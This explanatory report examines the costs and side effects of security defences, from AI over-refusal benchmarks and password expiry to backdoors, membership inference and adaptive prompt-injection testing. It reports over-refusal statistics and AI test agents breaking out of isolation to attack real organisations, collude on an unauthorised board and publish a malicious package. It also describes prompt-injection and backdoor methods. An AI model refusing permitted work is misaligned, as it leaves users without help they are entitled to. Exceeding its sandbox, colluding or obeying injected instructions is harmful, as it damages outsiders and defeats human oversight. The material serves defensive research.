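*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions: one with a harmless human protein, one with a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one with a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Refusal rates for the harmless version ranged from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of these harmless requests, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both refused every request in the riskiest group, so the newer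 model's extra caution added no protection there. Grok 4.20 refused only 3% of the harmless requests and 82% of the riskiest.

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless tasks from its rate on the riskiest ones. Grok 4.20 came first with 0.79, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.23. However, the score counts every refusal in the riskiest group as correct, even though those requests came with a legitimate research purpose. One was for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could well be the first step towards an antidote. The tasks are also openly worded, so they do not test whether extra caution helps against people who disguise what they want.

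Many scientists now use AI models for jobs with many steps, and a refusal at any step stops the whole job. If a model refused 5% of steps at random, a ten-step job would finish only about 60% of the time. General tests no longer reveal much of this problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a September 2026 paper, reports that six models got near-perfect scores on the classic tests for over-refusal.

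Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with very strict filters. A writer for Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered them, though it no longer did the next day (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). In July, users complained about blocked questions on butterflies and mitochondria, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless, because filters miss things and users can trick them. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

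Anthropic justifies this in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It has also made false positives less disruptive. When the biology filter is triggered, a weaker model, Opus 5, answers instead, so the user still gets help with an ordinary question but may not get enough with a difficult one. Users can't always avoid the filter by choosing their words carefully. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that the checks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. An outsider could also use this to cause false positives on purpose.

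### How workarounds weaken a defence

People with work to do will look for a way around whatever stops them. *A cyber-risk framework for coordination of the prevention and preservation of behaviours* (Parkin and Chua, 2022) mentions people who use one password for several services and people who give their bank card details to a relative who does their shopping. They mean no harm, but they use the system in ways its designers didn't expect.

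A manager who discovers such habits may tighten the rules. Parkin and Chua warn that this makes a difficult task even harder, and some users will then leave for another service. For example, if Fabrikam finds that salespeople write their passwords on notes stuck to their laptops and responds by requiring longer passwords, there will probably be more notes.

Forced password changes are the best-known example. They are meant to lock out anyone who has stolen the old password. But somebody who has to invent a new password every three months may turn "Hawaii1" into "Hawaii2", and an attacker who knows the first will soon try the second.

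Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, measured how often an attacker who knows an old password can guess the new one. They obtained old password records from a university that made users change passwords every three months, and recovered enough of the passwords to study more than 7,700 accounts. They wrote a program that tries likely changes to an old password, such as raising a number by one or swapping a letter for a symbol. The program could get into about 17% of the accounts within five guesses at the login page. An attacker with a copy of the password file can guess as fast as a computer allows, and could find about 41% of the new passwords from old ones within three seconds each.

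Fabrikam's lockout would therefore not have protected the 17%. The study may overstate the problem a little, because it could include only accounts with at least one old password that the researchers had cracked, and the owners of those accounts may have been less careful than average. It also didn't compare them with people who never had to change their passwords, so it can't show that expiry made anyone's password weaker. It does show that expiry often fails at its main purpose, which is to keep out an attacker who has the old password.

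NIST's digital identity guidelines advised against routine password changes in 2017, and the 2025 revision forbids organisations that follow it from requiring them. An organisation must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. The guidelines also allow at most 100 wrong guesses in a row on one account, so Fabrikam could slow Eric's trick by allowing many more than five and still comply.

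### Security tests that broke into real organisations

Testing is part of defending a system, but it can also do damage. Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it can break into computers, to learn which safeguards it needs. The model is supposed to attack practice targets that are cut off from everyone else.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that this separation had failed. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

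Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents were supposed to be running in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

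Skipping such tests would be worse, because a company would release a model without knowing what it could do. But a test of hacking skills needs its own threat model, which treats the edge of the test environment as a trust boundary and the model being tested as a possible attacker. The victims had not agreed to take part, so an ordinary budget for the test would not include their losses. Defenders also learn less about their models when testing stops, and by the end of August Anthropic had halted its external hacking tests while it improved its precautions.

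### Adding up the costs

A rough formula puts these costs next to the benefits:

net benefit = a · s · L − n · f · c − R − H

Here, a is the number of attacks expected in some period, s is the share the defence stops and L is the average loss from an attack. On the other side, n is the number of legitimate uses, f is the share the defence wrongly blocks and c is the average cost of such a block. R is the running cost, including staff, computing power and delay. H is the expected harm from outages, new security holes, displaced attacks and tests that go wrong.

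For the filter with 1,000,000 messages a day, the first two terms are 99L − 1,000c. Even if the filter were free and never broke down, it would be worth having only if a malicious message did at least ten times as much damage as a blocked harmless one. Suppose a malicious message costs $100 on average and a blocked harmless one costs $5. The filter then prevents $9,900 of losses a day and causes $5,000. If it costs $2,000 a day to run, the net benefit is $2,900 a day. If a faulty update also causes $1 million of damage once every two years, that averages $1,370 a day and reduces the net benefit to about $1,530.

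Now suppose staff get tired of losing messages and ask their contacts to write to private accounts, which the filter doesn't check. If a fifth of both legitimate and malicious messages take that route, the first two terms shrink by a fifth and the others stay the same. The net benefit drops to about $550. The filter's test results would not change, because it would still catch 99% of the malicious messages it checks.

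Organisations usually know R, because they pay the bills, and can estimate s and f from tests. They seldom measure c, H or the loss of protection through workarounds. Harm to legitimate users is often hard to see from the server, and Parkin and Chua add that it may affect only a small group. They mention an American city that needed many temporary email addresses quickly while recovering from a ransomware attack. The email service mistook this for the start of a spam campaign and blocked it, which would have looked like a success in the provider's figures.

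A company can learn something about c by asking a random sample of the people it has blocked what they did next. It can estimate H from its own past outages and those of similar firms, though a rare disaster may be missing from both.

The formula is least helpful when L is enormous and a is tiny, as with the biological catastrophe Anthropic fears. Suppose a safeguard prevents a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the disaster without it is one in 10,000, the safeguard is worth $100 million a year. If the chance is one in 10 million, it is worth $100,000 a year, which the value of blocked biologists' lost time could easily exceed. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to choose between the two. Anthropic can still measure how many harmless requests it blocks and whether a stricter setting stops more of the disguised attacks in its tests. If the stricter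 setting doesn't stop more, the extra refusals are hard to justify, however large the possible disaster.

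## How do several defences interfere with one another?

Most systems have more than one defence. A company may filter its email, teach its staff to recognise fraud and have a second person approve large payments, so that an attack that gets past one layer must still get past the next. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Extra layers add less protection than they seem to if they all miss the same attacks, and a new layer can make an older one less effective. Such interference is hard to avoid inside an AI model, because many defences work by changing the same set of numbers.

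### Layers that miss the same attacks

Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. But if half of each layer's misses are attacks that the other two also miss, those attacks make up 5% of the total. The remaining misses seldom coincide, so about 5% of attacks get past all three layers, fifty times as many as if the failures were independent.

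A fourth layer with the same blind spot would still let about 5% of attacks through. A much worse layer that misses 30% of attacks but fails independently of the others would cut that to 1.5%. An extra layer that works differently can therefore be worth more than one that catches more attacks on its own.

Two AI filters trained on the same examples of harmful text will probably miss some of the same cases. Similarly, CrowdStrike's checking program missed the faulty update because it relied on the same wrong definition as the update.

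A defender can measure how much the misses of three layers overlap by running the same 1,000 attacks against each layer separately. If each layer misses 100 attacks and the misses are independent, about one attack will get past all three. If 50 do, the layers share a weakness, which the defender can identify by examining those 50 attacks.

Layers with different weaknesses stop more attacks, but they also block more harmless requests. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block about 3% if their mistakes don't overlap, but only 1% if they all block the same requests.

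### More guards, less security

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards to a nuclear site can backfire. He was responding to experts who had urged Congress to add guards and patrols after the attacks of September 2001. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three mechanisms in Sagan's argument as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

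A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats several layers at once. For example, one corrupt guard could cause this by giving away the patrol schedule. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of having at least one corrupt guard, and a site with 50 has about a 5% chance.

Shirking means people make less effort when they think somebody else will do the job. Suppose a guard who works alone misses 10% of forged passes. Two equally careful guards would jointly miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and starts to miss 35%, together they miss about 12%, which is worse than one guard alone. Overcompensation happens when people who feel safer take more risks, like employees who stop looking closely at email because they trust the filter.

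Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding more and more guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism could do harm under certain assumptions, but not how often it does so at real sites. Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts that don't affect each other's performance. He thought the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a task critical for security or safety. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) disagreed and called redundancy "of little relevance" to nuclear security.

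So there is little evidence that extra guards usually make a site less secure. But the argument does show that we can't calculate the guards' combined miss rate by simply multiplying their individual rates. The same problem can arise in software, because a programmer who knows that a firewall inspects every request may not bother to check the input again.

### What a model reveals about its training data

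Machine-learning models can interfere with their own defences more directly. In a *membership inference* attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so the attacker can submit the record and check the model's confidence.

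*Adversarial training* is a defence against a different attack, the doctored pictures that make a model misclassify what it sees. For each training picture x with correct label y, a program looks for the small change δ that causes the largest error ℓ. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that worst-case error:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

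Here f_θ is the model, and ε limits how large the change can be.

The model now has to give the right answer for each training picture and every slightly altered version of it, which gives each picture more influence on the model. As a result, the model's behaviour on training pictures differs more from its behaviour on new ones, and membership inference relies on that difference. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of such side effects, reports that the effect grows with the size of the model and shrinks with more training data.

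Their survey contains many similar cases. Some defenders delete unusual training records because an attacker may have planted them. The retrained model then memorises other records, which become easier to identify. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, protects against membership inference but can make doctored inputs more effective. It also tends to reduce accuracy most for minority groups.

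### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu and colleagues propose that two properties of models underlie these side effects. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record, and they measure it as

P(correct answer for the record, if it was in the training data) − P(correct answer, if it was not)

Suppose a model classifies a patient with very unusual symptoms correctly 95% of the time when the patient's record was in the training data, but only 20% of the time otherwise. The difference is 75 percentage points, so the model has largely memorised that patient. This can happen even when the model does well on new patients overall, so a defender who checks only for overfitting may miss it.

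The researchers list factors that affect a defence's effectiveness, another risk, or both, such as the amount of training data and the size of the model. To predict a side effect, they look for a factor linked to both. If the factor rises with both the defence's effectiveness and the risk, the defence should make that risk worse. If the factor rises with one and falls with the other, the defence should reduce the risk.

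The factors often imply opposite changes in risk. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors in the researchers' summary. Four of them suggest that adversarial training lowers the risk of membership inference, but the studies found that it raises the risk. Duddu and colleagues let an expert decide which factor matters most. For membership inference, it is how differently the model behaves on training records and on new ones. This choice is sensible because the attack exploits that difference, but leaving the choice to an expert makes the method hard to prove wrong.

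Predictions made in advance are a better test, and the researchers tried two. They first predicted that training a model to treat groups of people equally would make it harder to reconstruct someone's data from the model's output, but that this benefit would disappear when the model used many details about each person. Both parts held in a test on census records. With 10 details per person, the fairness training raised the attacker's average error from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30, it made no significant difference.

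The second prediction was that explanations would reveal facts about the training data as a whole. Many systems explain a model's answer by showing which details of the input most influenced it. The attacker used only these explanations to guess whether women made up 50% of the training data or some other share, and did better than chance for most shares. When the choice was between 50% and 10% and the model used 15 details, the attacker was right 65% to 81% of the time, depending on the type of explanation.

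The researchers compared this attack with random guessing, not with an attack on the model's ordinary answers. The comparison therefore shows that explanations leak information, but not that they leak anything an attacker couldn't learn from the ordinary answers. The researchers chose these two predictions from their list of 14 untested combinations because they already had the software.

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present *AMULET*, a free software library that makes such tests easier. It contains attacks, defences or both for eight risks. They used it to test two more of the 14 combinations and found little effect in either. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on how well an attacker could infer someone's race or sex, although it had barely worked as a defence on one of the two datasets. Removing unusual records made no difference to how closely a stolen copy of a model matched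 the original.

In a third experiment, Waheed and colleagues found a helpful but limited side effect. They planted a backdoor in a language model that judged whether short texts were positive or negative. They added a nonsense word to some training examples and labelled those examples with the answer they wanted the word to trigger later. They then trained the model with a strict form of differential privacy, which is not designed to stop backdoors.

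| Planted examples, out of 67,349 | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

Differential privacy limits the effect of a single record, but thousands of records pushing in the same direction still have a large effect. The defence would have looked excellent if tested only with 67 planted examples, and useless if tested only with 3,367.

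### Nine risks before and after a defence

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for side effects in language models more systematically. They describe a model M by a list of risk scores, called a risk vector:

R(M) = [r₁, r₂, …, r₉]

Developers usually check only whether a defence lowers the score it targets. Meng and colleagues also compared the other scores before and after adding the defence. Their nine measures fall into three groups.

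| Group | Measure | A higher score means that the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | Writes more toxic text |
| Safety | Misuse | Refuses fewer requests for help with illegal acts |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Refuses more harmless requests |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Makes more mistakes in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Agrees with more stereotyped statements |
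| Fairness | Bias query | Refuses fewer questions based on stereotypes |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Judges privacy problems less like people do |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Refuses fewer direct requests for private information |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Reveals more real email addresses |

The researchers examined 32 defended models. They made 18 themselves by applying six defences to three base models, and the developers of various defences had released the other 14. For each model, they compared the six measures outside the group that the defence targeted. That gave 192 comparisons, or 166 after they left out the 26 in which the original risk and the change were both very small.

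Each test ran five times on the original model and five times on the defended one. In 128 comparisons (77.1%), a standard statistical test found a difference larger than random variation.

| Models | Comparisons | Other risk rose | Other risk fell | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 made by the researchers | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released by others | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| All 32 | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

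About two-thirds of the significant changes increased risk, but this majority comes almost entirely from the released models. Among the models the researchers made themselves, increases and decreases were nearly balanced. In these models, fairness defences raised other risks 22 times and lowered them 8 times, while safety defences raised them 9 times and lowered them 17 times.

Some of the increases were large. One privacy defence, which trains a model to forget chosen material, raised the misuse score of a small Llama model from 0.37 to 0.50, meaning that the model refused half of harmful requests instead of 63%. The same defence lowered the score on two larger models, so a developer has to measure a defence's side effects on their own model rather than rely on results from other models.

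### What direct questions missed

One of the released models was a version of Mistral that its developers had trained to resist jailbreaks. When the researchers asked directly for private information, both the original and the defended model refused every time. The researchers then tried to get the models to reveal real email addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive, by showing them some names and addresses followed by an unfinished sentence such as "the email address of [name] is". The original model completed it correctly 34% of the time, and the defended model 54%.

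The direct question could not have revealed an increase in what the model had memorised, because the model refused to answer. An unfinished sentence may not look like a request that the model should refuse. The same pair of models showed a similar pattern for bias. Both refused every question based on a stereotype, but agreement with stereotyped statements rose from 19% to 49%.

Meng and colleagues call the direct questions a weak test and warn that they create a false sense of trustworthiness. One of the two privacy tests measures what the model will reveal, and the other measures what it can reproduce. A developer needs both tests because an attacker who can't get past the jailbreak defence may try to extract email addresses instead.

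### Is the defence to blame?

Any further training changes a model, so the defences may not have caused these increases. To check, Meng and colleagues took four cases where another risk had risen and trained the same base models on school maths problems instead, for the same number of steps with similar settings.

| Base model and type of defence | Risk measured | Change with the defence | Change with maths training |
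|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, privacy | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, fairness | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, fairness | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters, fairness | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

The maths training lowered the risk in two cases and raised it in the other two by about a third as much as the defence did, so ordinary training may explain part of the increase in those two. Four chosen cases and one kind of replacement training aren't enough to determine how much of the overall pattern is due to the defences.

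In seven cases, the researchers also examined the models' neurons, the small units that each produce a number, called an activation, for a given input. They found neurons that affected both the targeted risk and another one. Raising the activation of some of these neurons lowered one risk and raised the other. In the five cases where the other risk had increased, restoring 52 to 165 such neurons to their original activations reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase. Doing the same to similar neurons chosen at random reversed almost none of it.

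This is fairly good evidence that these neurons contribute to the problem. However, the researchers measured the increase by the probability of a single telltale word, such as "Sure" at the start of an answer to a harmful request, which is a much narrower test than the risk scores.

Their proposed remedy keeps these neurons' parameters fixed while the defence trains the rest of the model. They tested it in the same five cases, this time measuring the full risk scores. It reversed between 35% and 196% of the increase in risk, and the defences still met their original targets. A figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence. One of the five cases barely tests the remedy, because the score had risen only from 0.590 to 0.599.

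A developer can use the remedy only after discovering which other risk has increased and finding the neurons involved. Freezing neurons also changes the defence, so it could have its own side effects. Meng and colleagues checked the targeted risk, the risk that had increased and the model's general knowledge, but they did not report the rest of the risk vector.

### How far to trust the 77%

Percentage changes can mislead when a risk starts near zero. On the Gemma model, one safety defence raised the privacy-query score from 0.024 to 0.312. This increase of more than 1,200% is also serious in absolute terms, because the model went from answering about 2% of requests for private information to answering 31%. Another safety defence lowered the same score from 0.024 to 0.016, which the paper presents as a 33.5% improvement. The paper's own rule excludes comparisons where both the starting score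 and the change are this small, so it should have left this one out. A few cases like this would not alter the overall picture, but readers should look at the raw scores.

Running many statistical tests also produces some false findings. If no defence had any side effects, about 8 of the 166 comparisons would still have passed the test by chance. That is far fewer than the 128 that passed, so most of the changes are probably real.

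A change can pass the test and still be too small to matter. One privacy defence raised bias agreement from 0.415 to 0.424, which counts as an increase just as the rise from 19% to 49% does. The five runs used the same prompts and the same trained model, and for several released models their scores were identical to three decimal places, so even a tiny difference can pass. The runs don't show whether different prompts would give the same result, or whether training the defence again would produce the same side effects.

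All 32 models were open, with at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and many are now old. The study also excluded defences that sit outside the model, such as Anthropic's separate classifiers. These don't alter the model's parameters, so they can't cause this kind of side effect. The 77% therefore shows that side effects are common among defences that retrain small models, but it is a poor estimate for a large commercial system.

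### Testing defences together

Meng and colleagues tested one defence at a time, so their results don't show what happens when a developer combines several. Duddu and colleagues mention some combinations that conflict. For example, a company can prove that somebody stole its model by checking whether certain doctored inputs fool both the original and the suspected copy, but adversarial training weakens this test because it makes a model harder to fool.

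For any risk score r, a developer can calculate how much two defences A and B affect each other:

interaction = r(A and B) − r(A) − r(B) + r(neither)

Suppose a model leaks private data in 20% of tests with no defence, 22% with defence A, 21% with defence B and 35% with both. The interaction is 35 − 22 − 21 + 20 = 12 percentage points. Testing each defence separately would show increases of only two points and one point, and the developer might reasonably accept both.

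Testing every combination of defences soon requires a large number of runs. Five defences can be on or off in 32 ways, so nine measures with five runs each would need 1,440 runs. A developer can instead test all five together and then with each one removed in turn, which takes only six combinations. If a risk falls when the developer removes a defence, that defence was contributing to it. This method can miss a problem that either of two defences would cause alone, because removing one leaves the other to cause it. Testing a seventh combination, with no defences, would at least show that the five together have raised the risk.

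## How is a defence tested against an attacker who knows about it?

Meng and colleagues put the same questions to each model before and after adding a defence. This is a reasonable way to look for side effects, but it doesn't test well whether a defence stops attackers, because they can change what they send. In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Owners may still keep a design secret, but they shouldn't depend on its secrecy, because replacing a leaked design may take months, while replacing a leaked key can take minutes. Testers who follow this principle use an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

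Suppose Fabrikam gives its salespeople an AI assistant that reads their email and can send replies. An outsider could email a salesperson instructions for the assistant to forward the customer list. This is *prompt injection*, text placed in material an AI system reads and meant to make the system act against its user's wishes. Fabrikam collects 200 such messages from the internet, trains a filter on them and finds that it blocks all 200. This test doesn't measure how well the filter blocks new messages, because it was trained on the same 200. An attacker will write a new message, and may try several versions on a copy of the filter before sending one.

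### Broken defences for image classifiers

Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, through work such as Carlini and Wagner's attacks on detectors of doctored pictures. Two later papers are standard references: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). In this field, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

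The title of the 2018 paper refers to a specific testing mistake. An attack program usually changes a picture step by step, following a slope (the gradient) towards the wrong answer. A defence can make that slope flat or noisy, so the program can't follow it. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker may find them another way, for example by making them on an undefended classifier and then trying them on the defended one. A tester who runs only the first kind of attack would wrongly conclude that the defence works.

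### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models had overlooked these lessons. Developers mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or ran a general attack program without adapting it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of these defences add instructions to the model's prompt or train the model on examples of attacks. Others put a separate filter around the model or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

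The researchers used four families of attack that follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which words to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the best texts so far, and the program keeps a varied collection of them. For the fourth family, more than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

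The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model with extra training against prompt injection. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks with planted attacks. Nasr and colleagues got 5% with a known attack text and 96% with their search attack.

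Their results for other combinations of model and defence help to explain the gap:

| Model and defence | Known attack text | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, none | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
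| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |

MetaSecAlign's training prevented most of the successful attacks that used the known text but almost none of those that used search, although the search attack needed more than twice as many queries. The known text had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect result on that test.

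PIGuard resisted the search better than the other filters, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Spotlighting, which uses special symbols to separate trusted from untrusted text, made no difference to most models. The researchers conclude that defences of this kind add no robustness, but their figures for GPT-5 Mini show a sizeable drop in attack success.

Another defence, MELON, worked slightly better when its method was secret. It runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action again. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 when the attacker didn't know the method. An attacker who knew it soon found texts that made the model act differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

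The study doesn't rank the 12 defences, since the researchers chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each and the test sets differed. They also left out defences that make the AI system plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a system is bound to fail because the plan is already fixed when the system reads the text. The researchers note that this design suits only some tasks. The results discredit a way of testing and the 12 defences, but they don't show that every defence against prompt injection will fail.

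### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind had encountered the same problem in Gemini a few months earlier. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who plants text in an email or calendar entry that the user asks Gemini to summarise. The attacker wants Gemini to send out private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number, but doesn't know the number or the conversation, so the same text must work on many users. The researchers developed each attack on one set of invented conversations and tested it on another.

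In every setting they tried on an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one of their three automated attacks succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations. Writing a highly successful text cost the attacker less than $10.

The researchers then added eight defences, one at a time, and compared attack texts written against the undefended model with texts written against the defence. The texts written against the defence did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight, the older texts worked better. The researchers suspect that the defence confused the attack program without making the model safe, a problem already known from image classifiers. A tester should therefore repeat old attacks as well as try new ones.

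Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. The researchers first tested it on 1,799 prompts containing texts written to attack Gemini 2.0. These had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then adapted the attacks to Gemini 2.5.

| Where the attacker hides the text | Attack | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
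| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP has an attacking model write many variations of an attack and develops those that come closest to causing the desired action. In the actor-critic attack, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed.

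On average, the training cut attack success by 47 percentage points, but the only attack it nearly eliminated was the one that writes gibberish. The training data included the email function but not the calendar one, and TAP's success rate fell by 46 points on email but only 5 on the calendar. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness from the 18% alone.

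Combining defences worked much better. TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2% with an added warning not to reveal private information. But the warning would also hinder users who want the assistant to share such information with somebody they trust. All these tests left out the other protections in Google's public product, so they don't show how often an attack on a real user would succeed.

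### Replies in 2026

More developers now test against adaptive attackers, but the tests vary in quality. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stop most fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The fixed test had 420 cases, while the adaptive test used 40 that the researchers had picked because they were vulnerable, so part of the gap comes from the choice of cases. They used a smaller set because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have taken too many resources.

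*MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious passages from documents. Its developers assumed an attacker who knew the method and all its settings, and reported attack success rates of 4.76% on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. They used a single attack that they designed themselves, which planted two passages at opposite ends of a document. An adaptive test should also let the attacker see which passages the defence removed and try again, as a real attacker would.

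Defences outside the model have done better so far. Progent, for example, checks each action an AI agent tries to take against a set of rules, regardless of what text the agent has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 25.8% without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to exploit the part of Progent that updates the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time.

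Testers should be suspicious when an attack designed with knowledge of the defence does worse than one designed without it. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the request made the agent less likely to follow it, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. They tried one handwritten attack on one small model, and their company is building products on the same approach. The defence also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and required about 15 times as many calls to the model per task.

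*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer test, in which an attacking program revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. The test covered nine arrangements of defences and more than 20,000 attacks. Every arrangement that relied on the model for protection eventually leaked secrets. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it. However, Fabrikam's filter would have a harder task, because a program can search an answer for a known password more easily than it can decide whether a salesperson really wanted to send an email.

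### What zero successes in 300 trials shows

If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 trials, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and smaller when p is higher. If all 300 fail, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is approximately 3/n, which gives 1% for 300 trials and 0.02% for the 15,000 attacks on the output filter.

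A rate of 1% is not always low. Somebody who sends the same kind of message to 10,000 inboxes could still expect 100 successes.

The calculation also works only if the 300 trials are independent. If Fabrikam tries ten attack texts in 30 inboxes each, and a text tends to work either in every inbox or in none, it has effectively run ten trials. Zero successes in ten trials only shows that the attack success rate is below about 26%.

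Testers can't simply extrapolate an attacker's success rate from one attempt to many. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its Claude Opus 4.5 model, against which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures for ten and a hundred attempts would be about 38% and 99%. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to attack than others. An average rate hides this difference, so testers need to measure success at several numbers of attempts.

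The bound doesn't cover attacks of a different kind, because the 300 trials contained none. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and scores while they look for a text that works. The researchers tested it in 100 scenarios on several models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the protections outside the models switched off.

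When smaller Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios at up to 150 queries each. By the 3/n rule, the success rate of such attacks should be below 3%. When Argon itself ran the attack, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full budget of 320 queries. One of the smaller models also succeeded in eight scenarios once it could read Argon's reasoning. The 3% bound was valid only for the earlier attackers, with the information and query budget they had.

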